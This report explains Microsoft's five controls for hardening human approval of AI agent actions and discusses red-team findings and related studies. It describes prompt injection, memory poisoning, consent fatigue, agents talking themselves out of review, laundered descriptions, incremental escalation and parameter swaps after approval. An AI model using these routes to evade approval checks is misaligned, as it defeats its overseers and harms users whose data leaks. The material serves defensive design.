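# Consent architecture hardening: Microsoft's guidance on protecting human approval of AI agent actions

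## The Microsoft document and the red-team findings behind it

Consent architecture hardening is a set of five controls for systems in which a person must approve what an AI agent does. The Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, proposed it on 4 June 2026 in version 2.0 of its taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems. The controls address four ways an approval step can fail: a request misleads the approver, the harm is spread across steps that each look harmless, so many requests arrive that nobody reads them, or no request appears.

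### Agents, tool calls and approval

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. It may send email, edit a database or run commands on a computer. A language model generates tool calls, and the software around the model carries them out. A tool call is the exact operation and parameters that the agent submits for execution. For an email, it contains the recipient, the text and any attachment.

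In human-in-the-loop (HitL) approval, the software holds a tool call, shows a person an approval request, and executes the call only if that person allows it. The protection this gives depends on which calls the software holds, what information the request includes, and how many other requests the same person has already answered.

Approval matters most when an agent may have read hostile content. An agent that works with email, web pages or shared documents reads text that strangers wrote, and a language model can't reliably separate the material it is working on from instructions it should follow. Someone who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to change what the agent does. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, though Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA). In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the whitepaper that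 contains version 1.0 of the taxonomy, Bryan, Severi and colleagues judged it potentially the most significant failure, because it is inherent in any system that takes in outside data and because it leads to other failures.

In their case study, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a memory that it could read and write on its own. A single hostile email planted a false standing rule in that memory, and the assistant then forwarded internal correspondence to an outsider in four of ten test cases. When the team instructed the assistant to check its memory before every reply, the rate rose above 80%. The test was small. The assistant needed no human approval to store the rule or forward the correspondence. Among other remedies, Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside authentication or validation before anything enters the memory.

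A person who reviews the tool call has not absorbed the hostile instruction behind it and can still recognise that something is wrong. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* accordingly treats human review as a governance mechanism that prevents an agent from authorizing its own consequential actions. Fixed rules can provide some of the same protection. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a policy under which data may leave a system only for destinations that fit the data's confidentiality label, with the user brought in when, for example, an action might reveal information to someone who previously lacked access to it. This leaves human approval for cases that rules handle badly. Sending a document to a new address can be routine or a leak, and the difference may depend on facts that only the user knows.

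### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Microsoft released version 1.0 on 24 April 2025 (*AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, 2025). The whitepaper has more than two dozen authors. Pete Bryan led the taxonomy and Giorgio Severi led the case study on memory. Microsoft said in its announcement that the catalogue drew on red teaming of the company's own agents, review by other Microsoft teams, and interviews with outside practitioners.

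The catalogue contains 27 failure modes. Bryan and colleagues divide them into security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, and safety failures, which harm users or society. They also separate novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. They class HitL bypass as an existing security failure. They define it as an attacker exploiting a flaw in the logic or the human part of the approval process to avoid the control or convince the user to approve a malicious action.

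Microsoft expects bypasses of human approval to cause more harm in agents because autonomous systems will have fewer approval steps. Designers will keep these steps for high-value actions, or ask only once for each pairing of agent and action, so each bypass will do more harm. In the sample scenario, a user receives a flood of approval requests, tires of reading them, and approves the one the attacker wanted.

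The safety failures include a related entry, "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", which can occur without an attacker. In its scenario, an agent is about to email a sensitive document to several addresses. The user sees a request to send an email, without the recipients or contents, and approves it. The document then goes to people who should not have it.

Version 1.0 already described much of the problem, but its remedies were more general. Bryan and colleagues told developers to consider the whole user experience and to make sure that the information a user needs for informed consent exists and is available. They warned that software has a poor record in this area, citing research on cookie banners and guidance on "MFA fatigue", in which an attacker wears a user down with repeated sign-in prompts. They also recommended logging to create an audit trail and deterministic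 controls on an agent's flow of execution, though they noted that such controls take away some of the autonomy that makes agents useful. This advice did not specify what an approval request should contain or which actions should trigger one.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces version 2.0 of the taxonomy and credits the AI Red Team as a whole, with no individual authors. Microsoft also issued an updated whitepaper, but the account of version 2.0 here is based on the announcement. The company gives four reasons for the revision. Open-source agent frameworks had spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to external tools, had become common and had accumulated vulnerabilities, with 99 published in 2025 for MCP-related software. Agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved from research into production.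 The red team also had a year of engagements to draw on, whereas Microsoft describes version 1.0 as largely forward-looking.

The revision adds seven failure modes:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- visual attacks on computer-use agents
- session context contamination
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of capabilities or architecture

Version 1.0 already included HitL bypass, so it is not on this list, but some of the additions also relate to approval. In session context contamination, data introduced early in a session biases an agent's later steps without triggering a control at any of them. Capability disclosure includes cases where an agent reveals the logic that triggers its approval requests.

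The larger change for approval is in the mitigations, four of which are new in version 2.0. Supply chain security covers the external tools and plugins an agent uses. Zero-trust inter-agent architecture requires agents to prove their identity to one another. Adversarial session hardening protects the context an agent accumulates as it works. Consent architecture hardening covers the approval step, where Microsoft replaces general advice on interface design with named controls. The announcement ends with tasks for the current quarter, including an audit of the user experience of human approval "as a security control".

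### What the red team found

Microsoft reports that human-in-the-loop (HitL) bypass was "the most consistently exploited failure mode, at very high frequency" over twelve months of engagements against deployed agentic systems. The red team bypassed human approval in several ways.

One was consent fatigue, in which an approver pays less attention as requests accumulate. (Anthropic, another AI developer, calls it approval fatigue.) The control works as designed, but the person approves requests without really reading them.

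Another was manipulation of what Microsoft calls probabilistic invocation. In some systems the model itself judges whether an action needs human review. An adversarial prompt, or even an ambiguous instruction, can influence that judgement and lead the agent to skip the review. Microsoft observes in its guidance on defense in depth that a model that reasons its way out of asking for review is showing the behaviour the review should have caught.

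The red team also used incremental escalation, a series of steps in which no single step clearly needs review but the combined result does. A reviewer who judges each step separately may judge them all correctly and still allow the harm.

Microsoft gives most weight to the observation that, in several engagements, the red team built complete attack chains that began with an external input and involved no human action after someone had started the agent. Some of these ended in exfiltration (removing data from the system) or lateral movement (spreading an intrusion from one system to others). Better wording in the approval request would not have stopped these attacks, because no person took part in them.

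Other findings help explain how an attack reaches the approval step. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and the red team frequently combined it with memory poisoning, which needs to succeed only once because the agent carries the planted instruction into later sessions. Incremental escalation was hard to detect because detection requires analysing behaviour across a whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Many of the highest-impact attack chains depended on details of the system's design, which the testers often obtained by asking the system.

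Skilled testers repeatedly got past human approval in deployed systems, by more than one route. This is good evidence that the failures occur, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The announcement names no systems and does not include the number of engagements or the number of systems that had an approval step. "Very high frequency" is undefined, so a reader cannot tell whether the red team succeeded in most of its attempts or in a modest share of a large number. Red teamers also look for failure and return to whatever works, so their ranking partly reflects their own choices. The findings do not show how often real attackers use these routes, or how often ordinary users approve a bad request when nobody is attacking them.

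NVIDIA's red team produced a different ranking. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which covers six months of assessments, lists a lack of access control as the most common failure. Agents held the credentials of individual users, yet anyone authorized on the internal network could operate them. The other recurring failures were tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, missing limits on outgoing network traffic, and passwords or keys stored in plain text. None of the four concerns human approval. The two rankings need not conflict, because the teams may have tested different kinds of agents. Most of NVIDIA's were connected to chat services, and the Microsoft announcement does not describe its sample. Also, an intruder who can operate an agent directly may receive its approval requests too, and would then have no approver to deceive. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume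 that Microsoft's ranking applies to agents in general.

According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human Who Answers For It*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report makes a similar point about approval. The report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the system that decides whether to ask for review is often the one an attacker can manipulate. The report is also Microsoft's, so it is not independent confirmation. In its figures from 90 days of monitoring AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, malicious link injection made up 52% of the observed attack activity, attempts to break a model's safety restrictions 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These figures classify attacks by technique and do not show how many reached an approval step.

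### The five controls

Microsoft recommends that designers split compound actions before presenting them for approval and summarize agent-written descriptions so that the wording cannot disguise an action. It also recommends that they scale the approval requirement with the action's reversibility (how fully and easily someone can undo it) and blast radius (how many people and systems, and how much data, it can affect if it goes wrong). Finally, it advises them to trigger approval deterministically and watch the frequency and pattern of requests for anomalies.

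| Control | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Splitting compound actions | One request contains several operations with different effects, and the approver overlooks the harmful one |
| Summarizing agent-written descriptions | Description laundering: the agent's own account makes a harmful action look benign |
| Tiers by reversibility and blast radius | Trivial requests use up attention, and a grave action gets no more scrutiny than a trivial one |
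| Deterministic invocation | The model judges that it need not ask, or hostile text leads it to that judgement |
| Anomaly detection on requests | Consent fatigue under a flood of requests, and perhaps incremental escalation |

Microsoft states only some of these pairings. It links the summaries to "description laundering", a term it does not define and which this report interprets from context. It also links monitoring approval frequency to consent fatigue. Deterministic invocation is the obvious counterpart to probabilistic invocation. The pairings for splitting and tiers are inferred from what those controls do.

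The five controls only partly match the findings. Microsoft presents all five as answers to patterns that its red team observed, yet its account of the engagements mentions neither compound actions nor laundered descriptions. The findings do include incremental escalation, but none of the controls is specifically for it. Splitting compound actions works inside a single request, whereas escalation spreads the harm over many. Monitoring the pattern of requests may catch some escalation, provided that the steps produce requests. Otherwise, catching it depends on adversarial session hardening, which tracks what an agent accumulates over a whole session.

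Microsoft also advises red teams to test complete systems over whole task flows, because evaluating the model alone will not reveal the chains that involve no human. The announcement doesn't describe any such test of the controls, or any comparison of a system before and after a developer adopted them. For now, the case for each control depends on how well its mechanism fits the failure it is meant to address.

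## What the approver is shown: splitting actions and describing them accurately

Two of the five controls change the content of an approval request: the splitting of compound actions, or decomposition, and the summarizing of descriptions.

In a scenario from Bryan and colleagues, a user unknowingly approves the emailing of a sensitive document. Closer attention would not have helped, because the user was not shown the facts that would have justified a refusal.

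### Building the request

Microsoft's announcement names the two controls but does not describe how to implement them. One workable sequence is to capture the pending tool calls, separate them by effect, describe each call from its parameters, and show the approver the description beside those parameters.

An agent's call has to be captured outside the model, after the model produces it and before anything executes, so that the approval system receives the same operation and parameters that would otherwise run. Microsoft has published a separate design for this, the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight fixed points in an agent's run where a policy can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action. The software that runs the agent then enforces the policy's decision.

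To separate actions, the software needs information about what each tool can do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that assigns every call a class of effect, such as read, write, delete, send or pay. A tool can have a fixed list of arguments with declared types. The gateway refuses any call with an unlisted argument, and always asks for approval when a tool has no list. This suits tools with a narrow purpose, such as sending email. Tools that run program code are harder to handle because one argument may contain any number of operations. The gateway flags such code for the approver without trying to break it down.

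The announcement also does not specify whether the separated operations become separate requests or separate lines in one request. Separate requests let a user allow one operation and refuse another, but they add prompts, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. One screen with a choice beside each operation would avoid most of that problem.

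The table applies the sequence to the email scenario. The names and the file are invented, and one of the three recipients is outside the company.

| Stage | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Original request | Allow the agent to send an email? |
| After splitting by effect | 1. Allow the agent to send an email inside the company? 2. Allow the agent to send an email outside the company? |
| After describing each operation from its tool call | 1. Send "Salaries 2026" to Dana Reyes and Tom Okafor, inside the company. 2. Send "Salaries 2026" to Lee Marsh, outside the company. |
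| With the parameters alongside | The same two lines, with each full address, the subject, the complete message and the attachment open to inspection |

Splitting the action shows the user that something will leave the company, which may be enough to make them stop. The description adds what will leave and who will receive it. Even the last version depends on information that the email tool call does not contain, such as whether the document is sensitive and whether Lee Marsh is entitled to it. The software can look up a confidentiality label and check the address against the company directory, but where no such records exist, the user has to know these things already.

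Leaving parameters off the screen can let more attacks through. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks a difference between the request and the task. When the display showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full display. The researchers chose the simulated approver's error rates, so the direction of this result is more informative than the figures.

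### Microsoft's two wordings

The announcement gives two different accounts of what should be summarized for the approver. Microsoft lists "semantic summarization of agent-constructed descriptions" among its mitigations, but in its actions for the quarter it tells developers to summarize "from the underlying tool calls (not from the agent's own description)". A developer who followed the mitigation literally would summarize the agent's description, which the action list rules out.

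Under the mitigation's wording, the summary is based on text that the agent wrote. Summarizing that text can remove padding and persuasive language, but it can't restore a fact the agent left out. If the agent describes an email to three people as an email to two, an accurate summary of that description will also mention two. Under the action list's wording, the summary is based on the tool call, which must contain all three addresses for the email to reach everyone. Microsoft probably means the same thing in both places, since it says the mitigation is meant to prevent description laundering, but the action list's wording is the better instruction to follow.

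Even then, the display can still include the agent's wording, because the file name and the message are parameters that the agent may have written. The display therefore has to show them as quoted content, clearly separate from its own labels.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the text can affect approval decisions by giving 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the call. In one case, the agent's description omitted a recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw that description and refused it when they saw the card.

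The card also led to the refusal of 16% of harmless requests, compared with none for the description. Most of these refusals were due to the test materials, since 88 of the 103 cited placeholder text used in place of the message. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2%.

The experiment shows that an agent's description can lack information the approver needs, and a summary of that description would lack it too. The experiment did not test such summaries, which are what the mitigation literally recommends. None of the approvers was a person, so these figures do not show how often people would catch the same requests.

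### When a language model writes the summary

Ordinary code can put a recipient and a file name into a fixed sentence, which is how the gateway's cards work, but a long message or a script won't fit in one. Microsoft's use of the word "semantic" suggests that the company expects a language model to summarize such material, although the announcement does not mention one.

A model that summarizes the action may omit the detail that matters or state it wrongly. It also has to read the parameters, which may include text from a stranger that the agent copied into a message, so indirect prompt injection can reach the summarizing model as well as the agent. A separate model that sees only the tool call is still exposed, but less so than the agent's own model, which has read everything else in the session.

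There is some evidence that models invent permissions in a related task. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the summaries that agents write for their own later use when software condenses a long history. Some contained authorizations or restrictions that the record did not support. Unsupported authorizations appeared in 7 summaries under one prompt and 4 under another. Approval summaries are much shorter and have a different purpose, so these numbers do not apply to them, but an invented authorization would be a serious error in an approval request.

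It is safer to let code fill in the fields that most decisions depend on, such as recipients, amounts and files, and to use a model only to summarize long text. The approver can then check the summary against the original beside it. This protection weakens if approvers read only the summary, which is likely when the original is long.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Splitting an action can also hide harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a report and, some steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A description based on that tool call would be accurate but would give the user no reason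 to refuse.

Splitting the action does not help here, because each step looks acceptable on its own. Copying rows into a file looks harmless, and the user asked for a report to be sent to the auditor. The red team's incremental escalation works the same way. The approver needs to see the combined effect as well as the separate operations.

Hossain and colleagues built an interface that shows both. It quotes the user's original instruction, lists the exact pending action, and displays a statement of the combined effect just above the decision buttons. For the invoices, the interface shows that the attachment was built from raw rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It does not label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the instruction. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it.

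The statement comes from a monitor that records what the tools actually did and ignores the agent's account. The monitor tracks the ancestry of each file. When the agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorded ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, because the new file may not contain anything from a particular input. A file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made a file as well as where it came from. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" and does not treat the action as safe.

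The researchers tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
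| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same information around the action's effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The trial also used unpaid volunteers, split requests evenly between harmful and harmless, and had no preregistered analysis.

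The row for exact parameters is the closest test of Microsoft's second control. Participants who saw exact parameters still approved more than four in ten harmful requests. However, two-thirds of the harmful requests depended on earlier steps, which participants could not see from the parameters, and the interface did not show the user's original instruction either. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how well accurate parameters expose harm within a single call, but it suggests that accurate parameters are not enough on their own.

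Reviewers who see a statement of the combined effect depend on its being accurate. The statements in the user study were correct, but a monitor in use has to work out the effect itself. In a separate test of 120 harmful actions, the monitor identified 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did less well when the harm depended on earlier steps, identifying 69 of 80, and only 51 of 80 when the researchers withheld part of the record. Hossain and colleagues warn that people could trust a confident but wrong statement too much, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one. The combined statement gave no advantage over the log when harm passed through several intermediate files. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface.

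### The approved call must be the call that runs

An accurate approval request protects the user only if the software then executes the call the request described, a condition the announcement does not state. If a parameter can change after approval, the agent can perform an action the user did not approve.

European payment rules require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to all of a tool call's parameters. Their gateway stores the pending call and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. The user's phone signs the digest, and the gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent submits different parameters after approval, nothing runs. In scripted tests, substituting parameters after approval always succeeded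 when the approval was not tied to the call and never succeeded against this gateway.

Many existing tools lack this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms in agent-building software for which the researchers could measure it, three resisted changes after approval, one resisted some of them, and four allowed the call to change. Microsoft has a suitable design in its separate Agent Governance Toolkit. When Kodathala and colleagues tested that design, it rejected calls changed after approval and accepted each approval only once. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, similarly specifies that a human signs the exact action.

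Splitting makes this condition harder to meet, because if the user allows two operations out of three, the software must run only those two. A tool call may identify an attachment only by its file name, and the contents can change while the name stays the same, so the fingerprint should cover the contents. Even complete binding does not protect a user who has misunderstood an accurate request.

### Whether to include the agent's reasoning

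Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes a different view of what belongs in a request. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of impact, and the execution history. The stated aim is to let the reviewer decide quickly. The history resembles the log that Hossain and colleagues tested. AWS does not specify who should write the description or the assessment.

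The agent's reasoning can explain the purpose of an action when the parameters don't. A payment to an unfamiliar company makes more sense if the agent explains that the company has taken over an existing supplier. The reasoning can also reveal an honest mistake, such as a misread instruction. But because the agent writes it, showing it to the approver can bring back the misleading descriptions that generating the summary from the tool call was meant to remove.

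The effect of the agent's explanation depends on how much weight the approver gives it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver programmed to always believe the explanation. Attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time when it appeared on an otherwise accurate card, the same rate as with the agent's description alone. Without the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. Because the approver's trust was built in, this result illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is. For the 15 language models tested as approvers, removing the explanation changed at most 2 of each model's 34 decisions. Neither test included human approvers.

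Microsoft's action list rules out using the agent's description as the source of the summary, but the agent's reasoning can still be shown elsewhere. The gateway's card labels the agent's explanation as untrusted and hides it until the user opens it. Quoting the user's original instruction, as Hossain and colleagues do, tells the approver much of the missing purpose in words the agent did not write. The instruction can't explain a fact the agent discovered during the task, such as the change of supplier. For that, the approver needs either the agent's explanation or a link to the document where the agent found the fact.

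## When a person is asked, and how closely: tiers, fixed triggers and monitoring

Microsoft's other three controls govern when an approval request appears and how much scrutiny it gets. They are approval tiers, deterministic invocation, and anomaly detection on the requests.

### Setting the tiers

Microsoft bases its tiers on reversibility and blast radius but doesn't specify thresholds or the number of tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents built in-house, has three levels for each dimension. The illustrative table below applies similar levels to single actions, though neither Microsoft nor TrustX proposes it.

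| Illustrative tiers | Affects one user or record | Affects a team | Affects the whole organization or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Run and log | Run and notify someone | One approval |
| Partly reversible | Run and notify someone | One approval | Two approvals |
| Irreversible | One approval | Two approvals | Agent has no permission |

The requirement rises one level for each step along either scale. The bottom right corner follows an argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Where harm is irreversible and could exceed what an institution will tolerate, the institution has to withhold the permission or send the action through a separate path with its own authorization and no agent, because detecting the harm or planning to undo it is not enough.

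The tier should depend on the whole tool call, because the same tool can do both trivial and serious things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) uses four tiers to label tool calls for research, and it puts a deletion limited by a filter in a different tier from an unfiltered one. It classifies saving a draft email as a reversible, low-impact change and puts sending an email to an outsider one tier higher.

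### The database example

In version 1.0 of the taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues describe a scenario that tests such a scheme. A user is discussing one record in a database table and tells the agent to "get rid of it". No attacker is involved, but the agent takes the ambiguous "it" to mean the table and deletes the whole table.

Suppose that the table holds 40,000 customer records and that the whole company uses it. The illustrative tiers then give these results:

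| Pending call | State of the backups | Position in the tier table | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one record | The record can be restored in full | Fully reversible, one record | Run and log |
| Delete one record | No copy exists | Irreversible, one record | One approval |
| Delete the table | A current copy exists | Fully reversible, whole organization | One approval |
| Delete the table | The last copy is from the night before | Partly reversible, whole organization | Two approvals |
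| Delete the table | No copy exists | Irreversible, whole organization | Agent has no permission |

The software classifies the call that the agent submitted, so it doesn't have to work out what "it" meant. A call to delete the table always waits for a person's approval or fails outright. A user who expected to delete one record will probably notice the mistake on reading that 40,000 are about to be deleted. If the agent understood correctly and a copy of the record exists, the deletion goes ahead without a prompt.

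Reversibility alone would put the first and third rows in the same tier, although restoring a table that everyone uses may interrupt the whole company's work. Microsoft's list of actions for the quarter tells developers to tier approvals "by reversibility" and leaves out blast radius, so the fuller wording in its mitigations is the better guide.

The classification also needs facts from outside the tool call. The software can count the matching records before it deletes anything, but it should get information about backups from the backup system, not the agent. A backup that the same agent can delete gives little protection. Even with a sound backup, a deletion may be harder to reverse than the table assumes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) scores irreversibility from 0 to 1 to price insurance for agents. It assigns 0.70 to a deletion with a way to restore the data and 1.00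 to a permanent deletion, but tells users to override these defaults where backups or transaction logs change what they can undo.

### Triggers in code

A tier table offers no protection if the model controls whether it is applied. Microsoft calls this the critical design mistake in its guidance on defense in depth. The same process, using the same context, produces both the action and any request for review. If hostile text in that context has led the model to attempt a harmful action, it may also have led it to treat the action as routine.

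Microsoft recommends defining the triggers in code and having the orchestrator enforce them. The orchestrator is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It checks each call against the rules and holds any that match, whatever the model has concluded. It can also step in during execution, which matters when a dangerous call comes late in a long task. Fixed triggers also let auditors check the log against a written rule. Microsoft says the application layer should "ideally" enforce review this way, so this is not an absolute requirement.

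Deterministic invocation is the only one of the five controls that directly addresses a chain with no approval request. Splitting an action and describing it accurately improve a request that already exists. Tiers specify which calls need approval, but a model that applies them itself can still skip the request. Monitoring counts requests, so it has nothing to count in such a chain. A monitor that also reads the log of tool calls could detect that an agent sent several emails outside the company without asking, but perhaps only after they had gone, whereas a fixed trigger holds the first email for approval.

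Deterministic invocation works only if the rule that triggers human approval covers the action. In version 1.0's case study, the email assistant could forward internal correspondence without approval, so enforcing its existing rules more strictly would not have helped. Someone first had to decide that forwarding to outsiders requires a person's approval. Microsoft's list of actions for the quarter omits deterministic invocation, although its own red team found the attacks that make it necessary.

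Some products already ask for approval only when they estimate that an action's risk is above a threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, lists the coding tool Cursor among them. Whether such a product meets Microsoft's standard depends on how it estimates risk. A rule based on the call's parameters would qualify, but a second language model that reads the same web pages as the agent would have much the same weakness as the agent.

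Fixed rules hold some harmless calls that a good model would let through, and every unnecessary approval request uses up some of the approver's attention. One compromise is to let a model add requests but never remove them. Hostile text could then trigger extra requests, which can contribute to consent fatigue, but it could not cancel a request that the rules require.

### AWS's tiers and gateway

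Amazon Web Services gives more detail than Microsoft on both tiers and enforcement. Its guidance on tiered oversight lets low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones need explicit approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. Only read-only operations run freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or a separate channel. Where to set the thresholds is a matter of judgement even within one company, since a harmless change to a file could run unattended under one AWS page and wait for a reviewer under the other.

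AWS's security page gives the same advice as Microsoft on who should classify the action. It warns against relying on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could lead the model to mark the request as low-risk. A model may suggest a classification, but deterministic logic must check it. That logic can combine fixed facts, such as the action's type and target, with changing signals, such as the time of day or how often similar requests have arrived.

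AWS enforces its rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model can't be responsible for its own limits because its plan can't be trusted. Checks inside the agent's or the tools' code are more robust than instructions to the model, but they become hard to audit when they are scattered over many services. The gateway blocks every call by default, and administrators write policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, to permit particular calls under particular conditions. One of AWS's examples permits a refund only below $500. AWS made the feature generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

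These policies allow or deny a call, so the approval tier needs another component that can wait for a person. AWS describes several, including a workflow service that pauses until an approval application returns an answer. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or default to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action.

The gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that can reach a database by another route is not subject to that database's rules. A deterministic rule can also be consistently wrong. In another of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The change looks stricter, but an order for 73 units that the old policy blocked would now go through. AWS provides software that proves such differences mathematically before a policy takes effect, but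 an administrator still has to decide what the organization should permit.

Standing approvals create a related gap, because a reviewer approves a pattern once and later calls that match it run without another approval request. AWS accepts this for routine work if each grant is revocable and limited to a specific command, form of parameters or resource. It advises against approving every future operation of a type, because that removes human oversight from all of them.

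### Monitoring the requests

Microsoft names no measure, threshold or response for its anomaly detection on approval requests. Three measures would be easy to collect:

- Requests per session would show a flood like the one in version 1.0's scenario for HitL bypass.
- Repeats after a refusal would show an agent that keeps submitting what the user has already turned down.
- Time to approve would show whether anyone could have read the request. The logs that AWS recommends, with the time of each notification and response, already contain it.

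A spike in approval requests, a resubmitted request and a very fast approval can each have an innocent explanation. A finance assistant may send 60 payment requests on the last day of the month and five on an ordinary day. An agent may resubmit a refused email because the user wanted a typo fixed. An approver who has seen the same weekly report twenty times can reasonably approve it in two seconds.

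Comparing a session with similar ones helps, but has limits. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for agent activity in general. They group past tasks into categories and record how many tool calls the harmless runs made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted a third party, and how much text the model processed. They set the threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile of the harmless runs, so about 5% of those runs exceed it.

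A similar threshold on approval requests would produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions that included 10 attacks, a monitor that caught every attack would also flag about 500 harmless sessions. This imbalance occurs whenever attacks are rare. An investigator who opened all 510 alerts would soon become fatigued too.

The response to an alert should therefore disrupt little and be easy to undo. Du and colleagues' system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by 50% so that a busy task does not stop repeatedly. They suggest that an interactive product could ask the user to confirm a call that breaks the policy. That makes sense for unusual activity, but it works poorly against consent fatigue because it sends another request to someone who has stopped reading them. Pausing the session or bringing in a second reviewer would be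 better in that case.

The full system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks without reducing the number of tasks completed. The system also blocks calls that break explicit limits or use unexpected tools, so this result does not show how much the activity thresholds contributed. The result also does not concern approval requests.

### Effects that are hard to classify

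Fixed tiers work best for tools with few possible effects. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* scores a reversible shell command at 0.65 and a destructive one at 0.95, but software can't always tell which kind a command is before it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests checking a list of forbidden actions first, then a list of permitted ones, and sending everything else, including unfamiliar commands, to a person. It also warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

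Blocking whatever the software can't classify is safer still, but it also stops more harmless work. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record from their monitor and blocked every "unknown" result, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending such cases to a human reviewer with a statement of what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then decide the cases that rules can't, which is a better use of attention than confirming the obvious ones.

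### Harm that accumulates

Incremental escalation is harder to handle, since every step may belong in the lowest tier. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a stateless rule checks only the current request, so it can cap one transfer at $200 but cannot detect that it is the tenth such transfer. Cedar excludes stateful operations by design, which keeps its policies fast and easy to analyse. Other software would have to keep the running total and supply it with each request. With several agents, that total can be out of date. For example, two agents may each find $100 left in a budget and each spend $80.

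Du and colleagues' system keeps such totals. For example, it can limit a task to three emails, or detect when an agent keeps a service offline by repeatedly restarting it, even though the agent is allowed to restart it. Totals would not catch the harm in the invoice example, because that harm takes only one email. To catch it, the software has to track where the file came from, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does.

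The researchers also tested that monitor as an automatic gate on agents built from two small language models. The agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. Of the 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps, the monitor identified 69 with its accumulated record and 16 without it. The attacks were scripted and no person approved anything, so the results support using history as a trigger but provide little evidence of what a reviewer would do next. They suggest that an action's tier should depend on the session so far as well as on the call.

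### Rules that an agent may disclose

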